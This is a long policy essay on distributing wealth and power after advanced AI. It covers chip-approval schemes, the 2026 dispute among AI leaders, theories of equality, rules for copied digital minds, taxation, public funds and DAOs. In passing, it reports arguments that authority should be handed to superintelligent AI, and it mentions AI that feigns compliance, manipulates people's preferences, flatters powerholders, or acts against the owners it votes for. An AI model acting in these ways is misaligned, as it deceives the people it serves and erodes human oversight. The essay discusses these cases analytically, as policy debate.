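Buterin suggested a similarly narrow arrangement in 2025, in which large AI chips would run only if three international bodies approved them every week. Any one of the bodies could withhold approval in an emergency and stop the world's industrial AI computing, perhaps for a year or two. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to shut down a rival while keeping their own chips running. The power to stop everything would still be valuable to a blackmailer, and governments would have to prevent anyone from building chips that run without approval.

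A coalition is looser still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes that democracies share AI chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. The coalition's rules might eventually apply almost worldwide without a world government, but excluded countries might also respond by building a rival bloc, which would bring back the arms race.

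Digital minds would create a new problem for any federation that voted. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* noted that people want everyone to have a vote, almost everyone to be free to reproduce, and nobody to be able to buy an election. These wishes would conflict if a rich citizen could pay for a million voting copies. The federation would have to limit the copies, limit their votes, or weight votes by something other than the number of minds.

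### The 2026 dispute between AI leaders

The heads of leading AI companies have argued in public about how much authority safety requires. In his June essay, Amodei called for a government agency that could block or reverse the release of dangerous AI models, as America's Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the four risks that outside testers would examine: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Amodei accepted Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to decide well, and said that was why Anthropic had earlier asked only for disclosure rules. He thought the risks had since become clear enough for binding rules.

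He also wanted limits on the state, including oversight of autonomous weapons by courts and legislatures. He argued that the government should not use fully autonomous weapons against its own people, and that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. In his view, neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

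In August, Sam Altman worried instead that fear of AI escaping control could leave AI in very few hands. He said that some people were so frightened of this that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley took this as a reference to Amodei, though Altman did not name him. Aviation gives some support to both men. Flying is very safe under strict certification, but two companies make most of the world's large airliners. The cost of developing an airliner would favour large companies even without the rules, as the cost of training models does in AI.

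Amodei and Altman have both expressed some support for regulating AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman responded favourably when Amodei called in September for slower AI development and a plan to regulate it. The same month, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that powerful AI should remain under human control and international oversight. Karpf questioned whether the industry should be setting its own pace, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

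The debate then turned to whether people should hand decisions to AI at all. In an October lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked what he called the "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will inevitably displace human rule. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his main evidence, that AI has eliminated far fewer jobs than believers in this future would once have predicted. He conceded that he could be wrong if AI-run companies began to outcompete those run by people. He published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), saying the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

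*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, cites unnamed sources who said some Anthropic employees believed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that if AI prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing its decisions causes avoidable deaths. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who similarly expected rule by a benevolent AI. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he feared extinction more.

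Mills also quoted opponents of this idea. Wang had written that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. The company replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", even if another system of government would be more efficient (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its story. Amodei said he opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free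 will*). He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with that complaint (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that people should stay in charge. All three lead companies or divisions selling AI that can make more decisions by itself, so their statements are weak evidence of what they will build. Governing can also be hard to separate from completing tasks. A hospital that lets AI read scans has delegated a task, but if the AI also decides who gets a scarce treatment, it is exercising authority over patients.

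Some of Amodei's earlier remarks come close to this line. He said that society should eventually turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using principles derived from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his November reply did not address these remarks. An AI that decided everyone's income would be doing much of a government's work, even if voters had chosen the principles it followed.

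## What fairness requires when output is very large

Voters choosing the principles AI uses to divide income would have to decide whether inequality still matters when everyone is rich. After enough growth, even people with a tiny share of output could live well. Whether they would still have reason to complain depends on what makes inequality bad, which philosophers disagree about.

Suppose the average income in a country is $20,000 and the poorer half of the population receives 8% of the total. Output then grows a thousandfold, but the poorer half's share falls to 0.1%.

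| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer half's share of income | 8% | 0.1% |
| Average income in the poorer half | $3,200 | $40,000 |
| Average income in the richer half | $36,800 | $39.96 million |
| Richer half's income as a multiple of the poorer half's | 11.5 | 999 |

The poorer half are 12.5 times richer than before, but their share of total income is one-eightieth of what it was. The richer half could once have doubled the poorer half's income by giving up 8.7% of their own, and now they could do it by giving up 0.1%.

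### Enough, priority and equality

Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters is whether people have enough, and that once they do, it is unimportant if others have more. Nearly all egalitarians agree that it is bad when people lack enough, so they dispute only the second part of his claim. If $30,000 a year is enough in this country, then on his view nobody has a complaint after the growth, whatever the richer half earns. But the amount that counts as enough may rise as society changes. If schools, courts and clinics came to assume that everybody had an AI assistant costing $60,000 a year, an income of $40,000 would no longer be enough.

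Derek Parfit described a different view, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who struggle to breathe because the air is thin and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down. Someone who holds this view cares how badly off people are, not how far behind others they are, and would welcome the growth. They would still object to the 0.1% share if the poorer half could easily have had more. Giving the poorer half another 0.9% of output would raise their average income to $400,000 and cost the richer half less than 1% of their income.

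People who think inequality is bad in itself face what Parfit named the Levelling Down Objection. If a fire destroyed the richer half's extra wealth and helped nobody, they would have to say that the fire made the world better in one way. Larry Temkin accepts this implication, but argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. He thinks a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than one where only some people are, but he doesn't think anyone should blind the sighted, because equality is not all that matters.

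Other egalitarians hold only that people who produce something together owe one another fair shares of it. On some versions of this view, those who contribute nothing have no claim, which would leave out almost everyone after full automation. Automated output might be more like a windfall than a joint product. Parfit found it far-fetched to say that manna from the sky belongs to whoever it falls on. Owners of AI could reply that they paid for their machines, though a founder could say this more convincingly than an heir whose fortune AI had managed for two centuries.

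### Equal starts

Ronald Dworkin wanted people to start with equal resources. He imagined castaways who each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on their island, until nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), a review of a book on this kind of theory, summarises his view that later inequality may reflect people's ambitions, such as a decision to invest instead of consume, but not the endowments they were born with.

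An example from Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* shows how much inequality this could allow. Everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year, and investments briefly grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent everything has the next $50,000. Dworkin's test permits that gap if both had the same opportunity to save, but not the gap between either of them and someone who inherited $1 billion before the boom.

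Fairness also counts against a wealth gap between generations. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical population of 100 billion a thousand years after the singularity, eight billion of whom were alive before it and have been investing ever since. Everyone else would be far poorer, largely because of when they were born.

### A generous ruler

Suppose a small council controls all the AI. It pays every resident $1 million a year, treats them kindly and keeps the rest of the output. Nobody can vote it out or take it to court.

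| View | Whether its supporters would accept the council |
|---|---|
| Everyone should have enough | Yes, if $1 million is enough and the payments are reliable |
| Benefits to the worse off matter more | Yes, unless another arrangement would do more good, with extra weight for the worse off |
| Resources should start equal | No, unless the council's wealth came from its members' choices after an equal start |
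| People should stand as equals | No, whatever it pays |

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defended the last of these views in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She treats equality as a relationship between people rather than a pattern in what they own. Equals, she writes, "do not live at the mercy of others' wills". The residents live at the mercy of the council even if it never misses a payment, so raising the payment to $10 million would not answer her objection. Letting the residents remove the council and enforce the payments in court would do much more to answer it.

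Once everyone has the freedoms needed to function as an equal citizen, Anderson accepts large income gaps to the extent that barriers stop people from turning money into status or political influence. She could therefore object less to a 999-fold income gap in a country where money couldn't buy elections than to an 11.5-fold gap in a country where it could.

She also wants the guarantee to last a lifetime. A person who gambled away an equal starting share would still be entitled to medical care, housing and a political voice. This matters more under full automation, because someone who had lost their capital could not earn it back by working.

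Parts of Anderson's theory would need rebuilding for an economy in which some people's work isn't needed. She expects most people who can work to get their income that way, and she defends fair pay by arguing that everyone's output depends on everyone else's work. Neither idea helps people whose work isn't needed. Her argument against living at another's mercy doesn't depend on work, so it would still apply.

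### Goods that stay scarce

An economy that makes a thousand times as much food and medicine still has the same amount of land on Earth. Suppose total income rises a thousandfold, the poorer half's income rises only 12.5-fold, and everyone spends a tenth of their income on land. The price of land then rises a thousandfold, and the poorer half's share of it by value falls from 8% to 0.1%. How much people can buy of anything in fixed supply depends on their share of income, so they can be much richer and still have to leave the places where they live.

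Astral Codex Ten treats unequal ownership of prestige goods, such as land on Earth and objects from before the singularity, as a fairly minor concern. The galaxy has about 400 billion stars, or more than 130 million for each of today's 3,000 or so billionaires, and people might also live in virtual worlds of their own design. This is a good answer for people who want space, but it doesn't help those who want to stay near their family or birthplace.

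More output cannot put more than a tenth of people in the top tenth. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) make the same point in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, where they describe pleasure that comes from relative status or power over others as "structurally scarce". Separate communities can ease the problem, because ten clubs can have ten presidents. In one of Astral Codex Ten's scenarios, the rich move to a world of their own, and the average person in the year 10,000 has never met anyone with a different level of wealth.

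Parfit considered a similar case, in which the two halves of humanity don't know that the other exists. Either one half has a welfare level of 100 and the other 200, or everyone is at 140. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a reason to prefer 140 for everyone, even though the average is lower, and so does someone who gives priority to the worse off. An objection based on domination would not apply if neither half had power over the other.

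Separation would still not give people an equal say over the long-term future. If ownership decides what happens to distant galaxies, the poorer half of the country gets 0.1% of the say, compared with 50% if everyone has one vote. Astral Codex Ten describes owners filling the galaxy with their descendants, or with people designed to their specifications, until those left on Earth are a negligible share of the population. The new population might be quite equal, with a low Gini coefficient, but the people on Earth would have had no part in deciding who lived there.

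### Fewer owners, fewer values

If a few people control the future, only a few sets of values will shape it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how many powerholders would be best, leaving aside whether their power is fair. One benefit of having more powerholders is moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care less about in exchange for something they care about more.

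The essay's main model has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. "Easygoers" care mostly about the Milky Way. When space goes to auction, the easygoers bid for nearby stars, which leaves distant galaxies cheap. A single bodhisattva could then buy an enormous region without taking anything the easygoers wanted.

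The value of the future in this model is the share of distant resources that goes to bodhisattvas:

value = *B* ÷ (*B* + *R*),

where *B* and *R* are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a group of 100 powerholders will probably contain neither, and the average value is about 1%. It rises to 9% with 1,000 powerholders, 43% with 10,000 and 50% with a million. After that, more powerholders make the result more predictable but no better on average.

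Larger groups can also pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose a person gets one unit of value from each dollar spent on their own project, and *m* units from each dollar that anyone spends on a shared one. Contributing together is worthwhile only if the number of people, *N*, is large enough:

*N* ≥ 1 ÷ *m*.

When *m* is 0.01, nobody would fund the shared project alone. But if 1,000 people agree to contribute a dollar each, each person gets ten dollars' worth of benefit. Forethought guesses that *m* could be as low as a millionth, in which case this benefit would keep growing until there are about a million powerholders.

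Powerholders might also think better about their values if they had to argue with equals, since a lone ruler may hear only from yes-men and flattering AI systems. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. Larger groups are also more likely to include someone who defends a rare but important moral idea. By about 10,000, at least one member would probably have asked AI to make the best case for every known set of values, so further growth would add little.

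Diversity also makes conflict more likely and coordination harder. A larger group of powerholders is more likely to include a "destroyer", who might start a wasteful race to grab space, or threaten to set off a physical process that would destroy the universe unless the others gave in. If between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, and one is enough to ruin everything, adding powerholders beyond about 10,000 does more harm than good. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that anyone could ruin everything alone, because the others would probably anticipate the attempt.

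The essay estimates that the best number of people is between 10,000 and a million. A million is only about one in 8,000 people alive, so moral diversity is a much stronger argument against a coup by a small group than against rule by a large class of wealthy shareholders. The case for giving everyone a say has to come mostly from fairness, which the model leaves out.

The figures are also very uncertain. Forethought's range for bodhisattvas alone is from one person in four to one in a million. The model treats powerholders as a random sample of humanity, but a group that seized power together would probably share a background and many values, so ten of them might bring little more diversity than one. The model's author thinks the true best number is higher, partly because of what the model omits.

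The model also uses a single set of values, assumed to be correct, to score every future. If the two groups were equally common, someone who thought the rivals were right would get the same figures but would count the rivals' share as the good part.

### When minds can be copied

Equal shares are harder to define when people can create new recipients. Suppose every mind is entitled to an equal share of $800 trillion a year, and eight billion people each receive $100,000. One owner then makes eight billion digital copies of a loyal mind. The population doubles, everyone's share falls to $50,000, and the copies collect $400 trillion. If minds also have votes, the copies cast half of them.

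The problem extends beyond software. Astral Codex Ten notes that one person with artificial wombs and robot nannies could have a million human children and expect society to support them all.

Refusing to pay digital minds could seriously wrong them if they are conscious. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind might gain far more well-being than a human from the same resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. Those minds might also think thousands of times faster and feel stronger pleasures. Anyone who wanted to maximise total well-being would then have a reason to give them nearly all resources.

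*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects to conflating one mind that benefits enormously from resources with a great many minds that each benefit to an ordinary degree. Limits on copying would address the problem of huge numbers of ordinary minds, but not the problem of a single mind with enormous claims.

Several rules would stop the owner from claiming half of all income, and they treat the copies very differently.

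| Rule | The owner with eight billion copies | The digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans receive shares | Gains no extra shares | Have no claim, even if they are conscious |
| Copies divide their creator's share | Still has one share in total | Get about a thousandth of a cent a year each |
| Creators must fund every copy for life | Must set aside $16 trillion | Have a secure income, but fewer come to exist |
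| Creators need a public licence for each copy | Can make only the permitted number | Can receive full shares, but fewer come to exist |

The $16 trillion figure comes from assuming that a decent life for a copy costs $100 a year and that investments earn 5%, so each copy needs a fund of $2,000. Requiring this fund protects both the public and the copies, but it lets the rich create far more minds than the poor can. Licences could give everyone the same allowance, though officials would then control who may reproduce.

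Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. This rules out ignoring digital minds merely because they are digital, but it still allows different rules for reproduction, since copying software is so much easier than raising a child. They also suggest that illegal copies might have less political power than otherwise similar minds. This would remove much of the reason to make them, but would also penalise the copies for what their creator did.

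Asking the copies for consent would not be enough to protect them. An owner could pick an unusually compliant mind, copy it a billion times and have a workforce that agreed to anything. Anderson's theory addresses this problem for humans by treating contracts in which people sign away their basic freedoms as void.

Any of these rules would require someone to check what was happening inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector whose code everyone could read. It would examine a machine, report any crime and then erase its memory of everything else.

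### Fair shares and efficient markets

The second welfare theorem gives economists a classic reason to think that a society can choose a fair distribution without giving up efficient markets. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Under the theorem's conditions, a competitive market can reach any such outcome if the government first redistributes what people own.

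Suppose Ann owns 100 loaves of bread and Ben owns 100 cheeses. Each spends half their wealth on bread and half on cheese, and both goods sell for $1 each. After trading, each has 50 loaves and 50 cheeses. If the government wants Ann to have 60 of each, it can transfer $20 from Ben to Ann and let them trade, without fixing prices or rationing cheese. Ann then buys 60 of each, and Ben buys 40 of each.

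The standard proof requires convexity, which means roughly that people prefer a mixture of goods to extremes and that large producers have no built-in cost advantage. Large AI developers do have one, because they can spread the fixed cost of training a model over more output. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) sets out what else the proof would need in an economy with superintelligent AI.

The government would have to decide whose welfare counts. If Ben is an AI, it can't call an outcome efficient without deciding whether his losses matter. If he copies himself after the transfer, there are three parties instead of two, and a plan for 60 and 40 no longer covers everyone. The government would therefore need laws on how copying and self-modification affect a mind's share.

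People's preferences also have to stay stable for long enough. After Ann receives her $20, a persuasive AI might convince her that she wants only cheese, and the market would then satisfy a preference the AI had created. An AI may also lack consistent preferences of its own. If it chooses bread in one setting and cheese in another, and no single ranking explains both choices, the government needs a fixed rule for deciding which choice reflects the AI's welfare.

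Money cannot make up for the loss of some rights. If no amount of bread would compensate Ann for losing control over her own mind, the government has to protect that control directly. It must also be able to check the result, which is difficult if an AI can appear to comply while doing something else. In Perrier's account, a government would have to decide rights and transfers together, instead of handing out money and leaving everything else to trade.

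Perrier shows only that the standard proof needs these conditions, not that they will fail. Markets might reach the chosen outcome in a way the proof doesn't cover. One of the paper's results also relaxes the convexity requirement when the population is very large and each participant is tiny, because irregularities in individual choices can then average out. That result would be little help if a few enormous AI systems did most of the trading.

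## How resources and control could be shared

A society that has agreed on a fair distribution still needs laws and institutions to produce it. A tax can spread the income from machines without changing who owns them. A public fund can spread ownership, but a few officials may vote its shares. Free computing can give everyone access to AI that one company still controls. Each policy would also need the agreement of different people.

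| Instrument | What it spreads | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes that pay for equal payments | Income | The legislature, and other countries if capital can leave |
| Public fund or personal shares | Ownership | The legislature, and courts if owners sue |
| Windfall clause | Income | The company that signs it |
| Public computing | Access to AI | Whoever pays for the chips |
| Antitrust | Control of an industry | Competition authorities and courts |
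| Bargaining over data | Income and some control | Producers of data, AI companies and competition authorities |
| Voting by token | Control of one organisation | Its founders |
| Space treaty | Ownership beyond Earth | Countries that can get there |

### Taxing wealth, spending and inheritance

Trammell and Patel mainly recommend a tax on capital whose rate rises with a person's wealth. If a large fortune grows by 12% a year and others by 10%, an annual tax of just under 2% on the large one keeps it from growing faster than the others. The tax would lower the economy's growth rate by discouraging saving, because in an automated economy reinvested income builds the machines that produce next year's output. They think the tax would be worth the slower growth to anyone who wants to limit inequality.

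A government could avoid discouraging saving by taxing all consumption at one flat rate and dividing the revenue equally. People would pay the same rate whether they spent their money now or later. Suppose one person in a community of ten owns all the machines and spends $1 million a year, while the other nine have no income. A 100% tax doubles the price of everything. After the equal payments, each of the nine can buy goods worth $50,000 at the old prices, and the owner can buy $550,000 worth. With a 900% tax, each of the nine can buy $90,000 worth and the owner $190,000. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proves that in an economy without labour, consumption approaches complete equality as the rate rises.

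The owner still has every machine at either rate. Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become completely concentrated under a flat tax, even if everyone starts with some capital. Large investors earn higher returns, so capital gradually moves to them. A flat tax slows this but doesn't stop it, because it takes the same proportion from large and small fortunes. Trammell and Patel therefore prefer a rate that rises with wealth, partly to keep political power widespread.

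Taxing inheritances may do less to discourage saving than taxing the living. People tend to care less about their heirs' spending than about their own, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps starting with a payment for every newborn. But such a tax would raise little from people who lived for centuries, or from trusts that never end. They also suggest making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. The foundations' 5% minimum would be far too low if capital earned 15% a year, because a fortune could still grow by about 10%.

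Land and minerals are easier to tax, because their owners cannot move them abroad and a tax does not reduce the amount that exists. But if an acre earns $100 a year, nobody will want to own it once the tax exceeds $100. Taxes on natural resources therefore cannot raise more than those resources earn, which today is at most about 5% of income. The United States collects about 25% of its output in taxes, so a 100% tax on resource income would replace at most about a fifth of that. Cities can raise more by taxing land that is valuable because other people live nearby, but this revenue would shrink if businesses could operate anywhere.

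### Taxes after wages

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that such a tax can raise, as a share of output:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly people's hours of work respond to their pay after tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when the capital share is one third and 9.5% when it is 90%. Reaching the maximum in the second case would take a tax rate of 95%.

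As wages shrink, Korinek and Lockwood would first shift taxes to consumption. A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all current American taxes. Over a lifetime, this is equivalent to taxing wages and existing wealth at about 27%, because people pay the tax when they spend either. The tax loses revenue mainly through evasion and work that households do for themselves. If a rich family's own robots cook its meals and build its furniture, the family buys less and pays less tax.

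By the same reasoning, some AI taxes are good and others are bad. A tax on the tokens a person uses for entertainment is a tax on consumption, but a tax on owning robots or chips, or on the tokens a laboratory uses to design drugs, raises the cost of producing something else. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid taxing production until AI systems began to use much of the economy's output for their own purposes. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy, and governments would have to tax the capital that AI systems hold.

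They compare setting that tax to harvesting a forest. In their simplest version, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4% a year. Suppose AI systems hold $100 trillion of capital that grows by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax raises $4.8 trillion at the end of the first year, and the capital still grows by about 15% a year. If people are less willing to wait for a larger payout, the best rate is about 11%. That raises nearly $13 trillion in the first year but cuts growth to about 7%, so after about 14 years it raises less each year than the lower rate would. Both calculations assume that a human government can still collect taxes from systems that run most of the economy.

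*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) adds a reason to tax hardware rather than software. In its model, output requires both physical machines and thinking. Once AI thinking is abundant, chips and robots become the bottleneck and earn nearly all the income, while AI software's share falls towards zero. A tax on tokens could help for a while but would eventually raise almost no revenue. The model largely leaves open the effects of monopoly power, so a developer with no real competitor might keep a larger share for longer than the model predicts.

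Growiec and colleagues also stress that equal payments must grow with the economy. A payment of $10,000 is a fifth of an average income of $50,000. If average income doubled every four years and the payment stayed the same, the payment would be only 0.6% of average income after 20 years. Owners of capital would have good reason to lobby against raising it.

Another plan, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have countries cap the total number of robots and chips. Companies would bid for permits to build them, and governments would pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Because companies would need a permit before building, the system would be harder to evade than a tax on finished machines. It would leave ownership of the machines as concentrated as before.

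### Giving everyone a share

Suppose a public fund owns 20% of a country's capital and pays out everything it earns. If capital receives a third of national income, the fund pays out 20% of a third, or 6.7% of national income. In a country with an average income of $60,000, that is $4,000 per person. If automation raises capital's share of income to 100%, the fund pays out 20% of national income, even if it buys no more capital and taxes stay the same. If average income has also risen tenfold by then, each person gets $120,000.

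Korinek and Lockwood describe public shareholding as insurance because the payments grow if AI replaces most workers, when wages and the taxes on them shrink. The payments stay modest if AI falls short of expectations.

However, a fund that pays out all its earnings will not keep its 20% share of capital. If capital earns 15% and private owners reinvest two thirds of that, their capital grows by 10% a year while the fund's stays the same size. After 25 years the fund owns 2.3%. To hold its share, it would also have to reinvest two thirds of its earnings, which would reduce the payout under full automation from 20% of national income to 6.7% and require voters to resist spending the rest.

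Governments could instead give shares directly to individuals, an idea known as universal basic capital. Among the policies Growiec and colleagues compare, only this one makes ownership itself more equal. They argue that people should not be able to sell their shares or accumulate other people's, because inequality would otherwise return. Inequality could also return if people received an endowment at birth and were free to spend it. A gift of $10,000 that earned 15% a year would grow to about $124,000 by the owner's 18th birthday, but the owner could then lose it all. Trammell and Patel suggest that it could become necessary to limit how fast people may spend.

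A gentler approach is to help small investors earn the same returns as large ones. Trammell and Patel propose making it easier for companies to sell shares to the public, or taxing them more if they stay private. This would help only people who have money to invest, and in 2022 about 42% of Americans owned no shares.

Under full public ownership, the state would own all the capital and divide the income equally. Trammell and Patel point out that the state would not have to plan production, because AI entrepreneurs could still compete using state-owned machines. But whoever controlled the state would control everything people lived on.

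### Windfall clauses

A windfall clause is a voluntary promise by an AI company to share exceptional profits widely. Suppose a company pledges half of any profit above 1% of world output, and world output is $100 trillion. If the company makes a profit of $3 trillion, it owes $1 trillion, which is half of the $2 trillion above the threshold. Divided equally among everyone alive, that would be about $125 each.

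The promise requires no legislation and costs the company nothing until its profits are extremely large, so it is easiest to obtain while such profits look unlikely. The company could easily weaken it by reinvesting income so that little appeared as profit, or by moving its best technology to a business that hadn't made the promise. A contract that outsiders could enforce in court would hold better than a statement on the company's website, but only while courts have power over the company.

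### The American proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes the transfer as a one-time 50% tax paid in shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund would pay dividends and provide money for housing and other public needs.

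*Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) puts the fund's expected value at $7 trillion, or about $20,000 per American. Norway's fund holds more than $300,000 per Norwegian. If the American fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each person would get about $800 a year. To pay this, the fund would have to receive dividends from the companies or sell shares. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as still struggling to make a profit.

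The idea has support from people who rarely agree. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has also shown interest in government stakes in AI companies, and his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) describes a survey in which 69% supported forcing AI companies to hand half their stock to a public fund. OpenAI and Amodei have published their own policy proposals for the economic effects of AI.

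Critics disagree about whether the government would control the AI companies or the companies would influence the government. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the plan would give the government major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. Zuckerman suspects that the companies may want public investors as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Both could be right. If a safety regulator delayed a new model and the fund lost 10% of its value, the loss would be $700 billion, or about $2,000 per American, and voters might object to the delay.

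If the government held shares without votes, it would have less control but would still want to protect its investment. A fund that owned a small part of every company in the economy would have much less reason to rescue any one of them, but it would also lack the influence that some supporters want. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public stakes. How much say citizens gained would depend on who voted the shares and whether those votes could change the outcome. At Anthropic, for example, the founders' single share outvotes all the others on most matters.

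### Computing for everyone

A government could buy chips and let universities, small companies or the public use them. It could run an open-weight model on them without any developer's permission, but it would need an agreement with a leading developer to offer the newest closed models. While chips are scarce, it would also have to outbid companies that want them. Officials who decide who may use a public data centre have some of the same power as the head of a private one.

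Equal allotments would remove that discretion. At the end of 2025 the world had the equivalent of 16 to 20 million H100 chips, or one for every 400 to 500 people. Each person's share would have been about three minutes of one chip's time a day. That is far too little to train a model, but people could pool their shares. A town of 100,000 would have 200 to 250 chips all day, enough to run at least 14 copies of a model the size of Amazon Ergo.

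If people could sell their allotments, many would probably sell to large AI companies. The sellers would gain an income, and the companies would end up running the chips again. If people could not sell, much of the computing time might go to waste. The allotments would also depend on the chips' owners continuing to honour them, because people cannot keep computing time in their own possession as they can a share certificate.

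### Antitrust and bargaining over data

Competition authorities can block mergers, break up companies or make a dominant supplier serve its rivals. Using these powers against a large AI developer can reduce its cost advantage. In an earlier example, a company with 100 million customers had to charge each of them $200 to cover the cost of training and running its model. If a court split it into two equal companies that each trained their own model, both would have to charge $300. Customers might still pay less than before if the original company had been charging far more than its costs, and there would be two independent developers instead of one. But antitrust cases often take years, and an AI lead may matter most for a few months.

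Antitrust law can also hinder people who want to bargain with AI companies. Vincent and colleagues propose collective bargaining, in which a trusted organisation would negotiate for journalists, researchers and others who pooled the rights to their work. It could ask for payment, limits on how a company uses the resulting model, or reports on what the company does with the data. A single newspaper has little leverage, because a developer can train on hundreds of others. An organisation that represented most of them could withhold work the developer needed.

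Independent businesses that agree on terms together may break competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create a legal safe harbour for them. The producers would also have to stop AI developers from copying their work without permission. To settle on a price, both sides would need to measure how much a given set of data improves a model, and researchers are still developing ways to do this. The producers' leverage would last only as long as developers needed new information from people.

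### Voting by token

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is designed to spread control without a board or chief executive. Its rules run as software on a blockchain, and members vote on changes with digital tokens. Some DAOs can act quickly. ConstitutionDAO raised more than $40 million in days to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution, and its software refunded the contributors after the bid failed.

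Most DAOs give each token one vote, so people who can afford more tokens get more votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 342 DAOs in which voters who each cast more than 5% of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Turnout averaged about 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary corporations. At Uniswap and Compound, two large financial DAOs, holders usually vote with less than 10% of the tokens. At 10% turnout, the holders of just over 5% of all tokens can decide the result.

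Anyone can also buy control. In 2024 an investor known as Humpy gathered enough Compound tokens to pass a proposal moving part of its reserves into a vault the investor controlled. Other researchers found people who held tokens only during a single vote. An analysis of 872 DAOs found that in about 7.5% of them, the founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide everything by themselves.

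AI agents could raise turnout by reading every proposal and voting as their owners wished. This would involve small holders in more decisions but would not give them more tokens. Balietti and colleagues also warn that agents might not serve their owners' interests. One vote per person would be fairer, but most DAOs let members stay anonymous, so one person could open many accounts. To ensure equal votes, a DAO would need someone to check its members' identities, and whoever did so would have considerable power over it.

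### Agreements between countries

Investors can move capital out of a country that taxes it, and automation would let them do so much faster. Suppose an investor has $1 billion of machines in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She keeps her existing machines in both but builds all new ones in the low-tax country. If she earns 5% a year and reinvests it all, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the other after about eight years. If automation raised her return to 100%, this would take about seven months. With robots, she would also need no local workforce, so she could build almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

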